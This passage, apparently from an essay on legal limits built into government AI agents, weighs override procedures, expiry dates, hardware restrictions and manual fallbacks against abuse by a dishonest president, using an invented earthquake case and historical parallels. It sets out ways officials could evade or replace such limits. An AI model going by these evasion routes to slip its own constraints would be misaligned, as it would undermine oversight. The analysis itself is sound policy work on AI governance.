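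- Expiry date: the limit lapses every four years unless the legislature renews it.
- Rehearsed fallback: the agency keeps enough trained staff to pay out 4 million dollars a day by hand, and they answer to the legislature afterwards.

The table shows how each would work in the invented case, assuming that the judges act as soon as the rules allow and that officials do not replace the system.

| Remedy | Relief left unpaid after the earthquake (of 210 million dollars) | What the president could spend after shutting out the legislature |
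|---|---|---|
| None | 210 million | Nothing |
| Delayed amendment | 60 million | Everything from day 11, if he controls the court |
| Public override | 70 million, unless the judges renew it | 140 million, if he controls the judges |
| Narrow scope | 110 million | 100 million, if he can pass it off as relief |
| Expiry date | 210 million | Nothing before the date, everything after it |
| Rehearsed fallback | 126 million | Up to 4 million a day, if the staff agree |

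No single remedy covers the whole period, but the exemption and the override together would. The exemption pays for days 5 to 14, and the override then lets judges release money until the legislature meets. Without a renewal, a dishonest president could obtain at most 240 million dollars through the two remedies.

Delaying a change before it takes effect is more practical for an AI limit than for an exchange rate, because the announcement gives citizens time to object or go to court without causing a run. But ten days is too long to wait when people need food, so a delay suits permanent changes better than emergency ones.

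O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change how every law-following agent in the government interprets a law. They suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes over these interpretations. American law already uses three-judge panels for certain election cases. Random selection makes it harder for a president to know in advance which judges to influence, but it offers little protection once he has appointed most district judges.

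An override can be burdensome as well as public. A minister who uses one might have to explain it to the legislature within a week, or submit to an automatic investigation. This burden resembles the exit cost in the monetary model, but officials will replace the system if that is easier than overriding it. An agency that can change models in minutes would therefore have little reason to use a strict override procedure.

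Legislators could make replacement harder by requiring any new system to contain the same limits and pass the same tests before an agency uses it. A hardware restriction could serve the same purpose, because it stays in place when the model changes. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the idea to the iPhone, whose hardware lets Apple control which apps people install. They suggest that Congress could require the government to run its agents only on chips restricted in this way.

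Narrow limits reduce the need for exits, but the two sides in the Claude dispute disagreed about what counts as narrow. The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei answered, according to Fortune, that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A ban on mass surveillance can be narrow in Amodei's sense if officials can recognize a forbidden programme before it begins. A ban that requires the AI to assess each target in battle is much more likely to interfere at a bad moment. Narrow limits also take less time to test, which partly answers the objection that law-following requirements would slow governments' adoption of AI.

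Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider old limits, but they help in an emergency only if they happen to fall at the right time. They are dangerous if a president can prevent the legislature from meeting when a limit is due to lapse. A safer version would keep the limit in force until the legislature has met and voted on it.

Staff need to practice the fallback because they forget how to do work that an AI has taken over. The relief agency could switch off its agents for two days a year and pay real claims by hand. It should also decide in advance what would start the fallback, such as two days of refused relief payments. This would work like a stop-loss rule, which sets in advance the loss at which an investor will sell. The IMF had no such rule when it lent to Argentina in January 2001.

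### When rulers control the exits

A dishonest government can abuse any exit from a hard limit. Under the Stuarts, Parliament and the courts repeatedly tried to restrain the Crown. A statute of 1624, for example, forbade it to sell monopolies over existing businesses. Mechanick describes how the kings evaded such restrictions by suspending laws, exempting chosen people from them, and dismissing judges who ruled against the Crown. Argentina's government used similar means. Cavallo loosened the central bank's charter under special powers Congress granted him for the crisis, and an emergency law later suspended the promise that deposits were untouchable.

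After the revolution of 1688, England's Parliament took control of the exits from the king's commitments away from him by making royal powers subordinate to statute. A judge could lose office only after a criminal conviction or by a vote of both houses. Mechanick argues that this also made the Crown more powerful, because lenders who expected repayment lent it much more, at lower interest. England's success had other causes, and one case from the seventeenth century cannot show how a modern government would treat its AI. But it suggests that an exit is safest when the official bound by the limit can neither open the exit nor create the conditions for opening it.

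This would be hard to arrange in the United States, where the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI to reject such an interpretation. If Congress could not, a president's lawyers could decide that almost any situation met the conditions for an override.

A limit with no exit is sometimes better than one with an exit. Suppose a real emergency occurs once in 20 years and a rigid limit then does 10 units of harm, an average of 0.5 a year. Suppose also that a ruler would abuse an exit once in 50 years. If the abuse does 100 units of harm, that averages 2 a year, and the rigid limit is better. If it does only 5 units, that averages 0.1 a year, and the exit is worth having, provided it prevents most of the harm in real emergencies.

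Relief payments probably belong in the second group, since auditors can trace stolen money and courts may recover some of it. A ban on using AI to alter election results belongs in the first. An earthquake might force a country to postpone an election, but it could never require a false count, and a ruler who falsifies the count may stay in power long enough to prevent a correction. Such a limit needs no override, though election officials should still be able to count the ballots by hand if the system breaks down.
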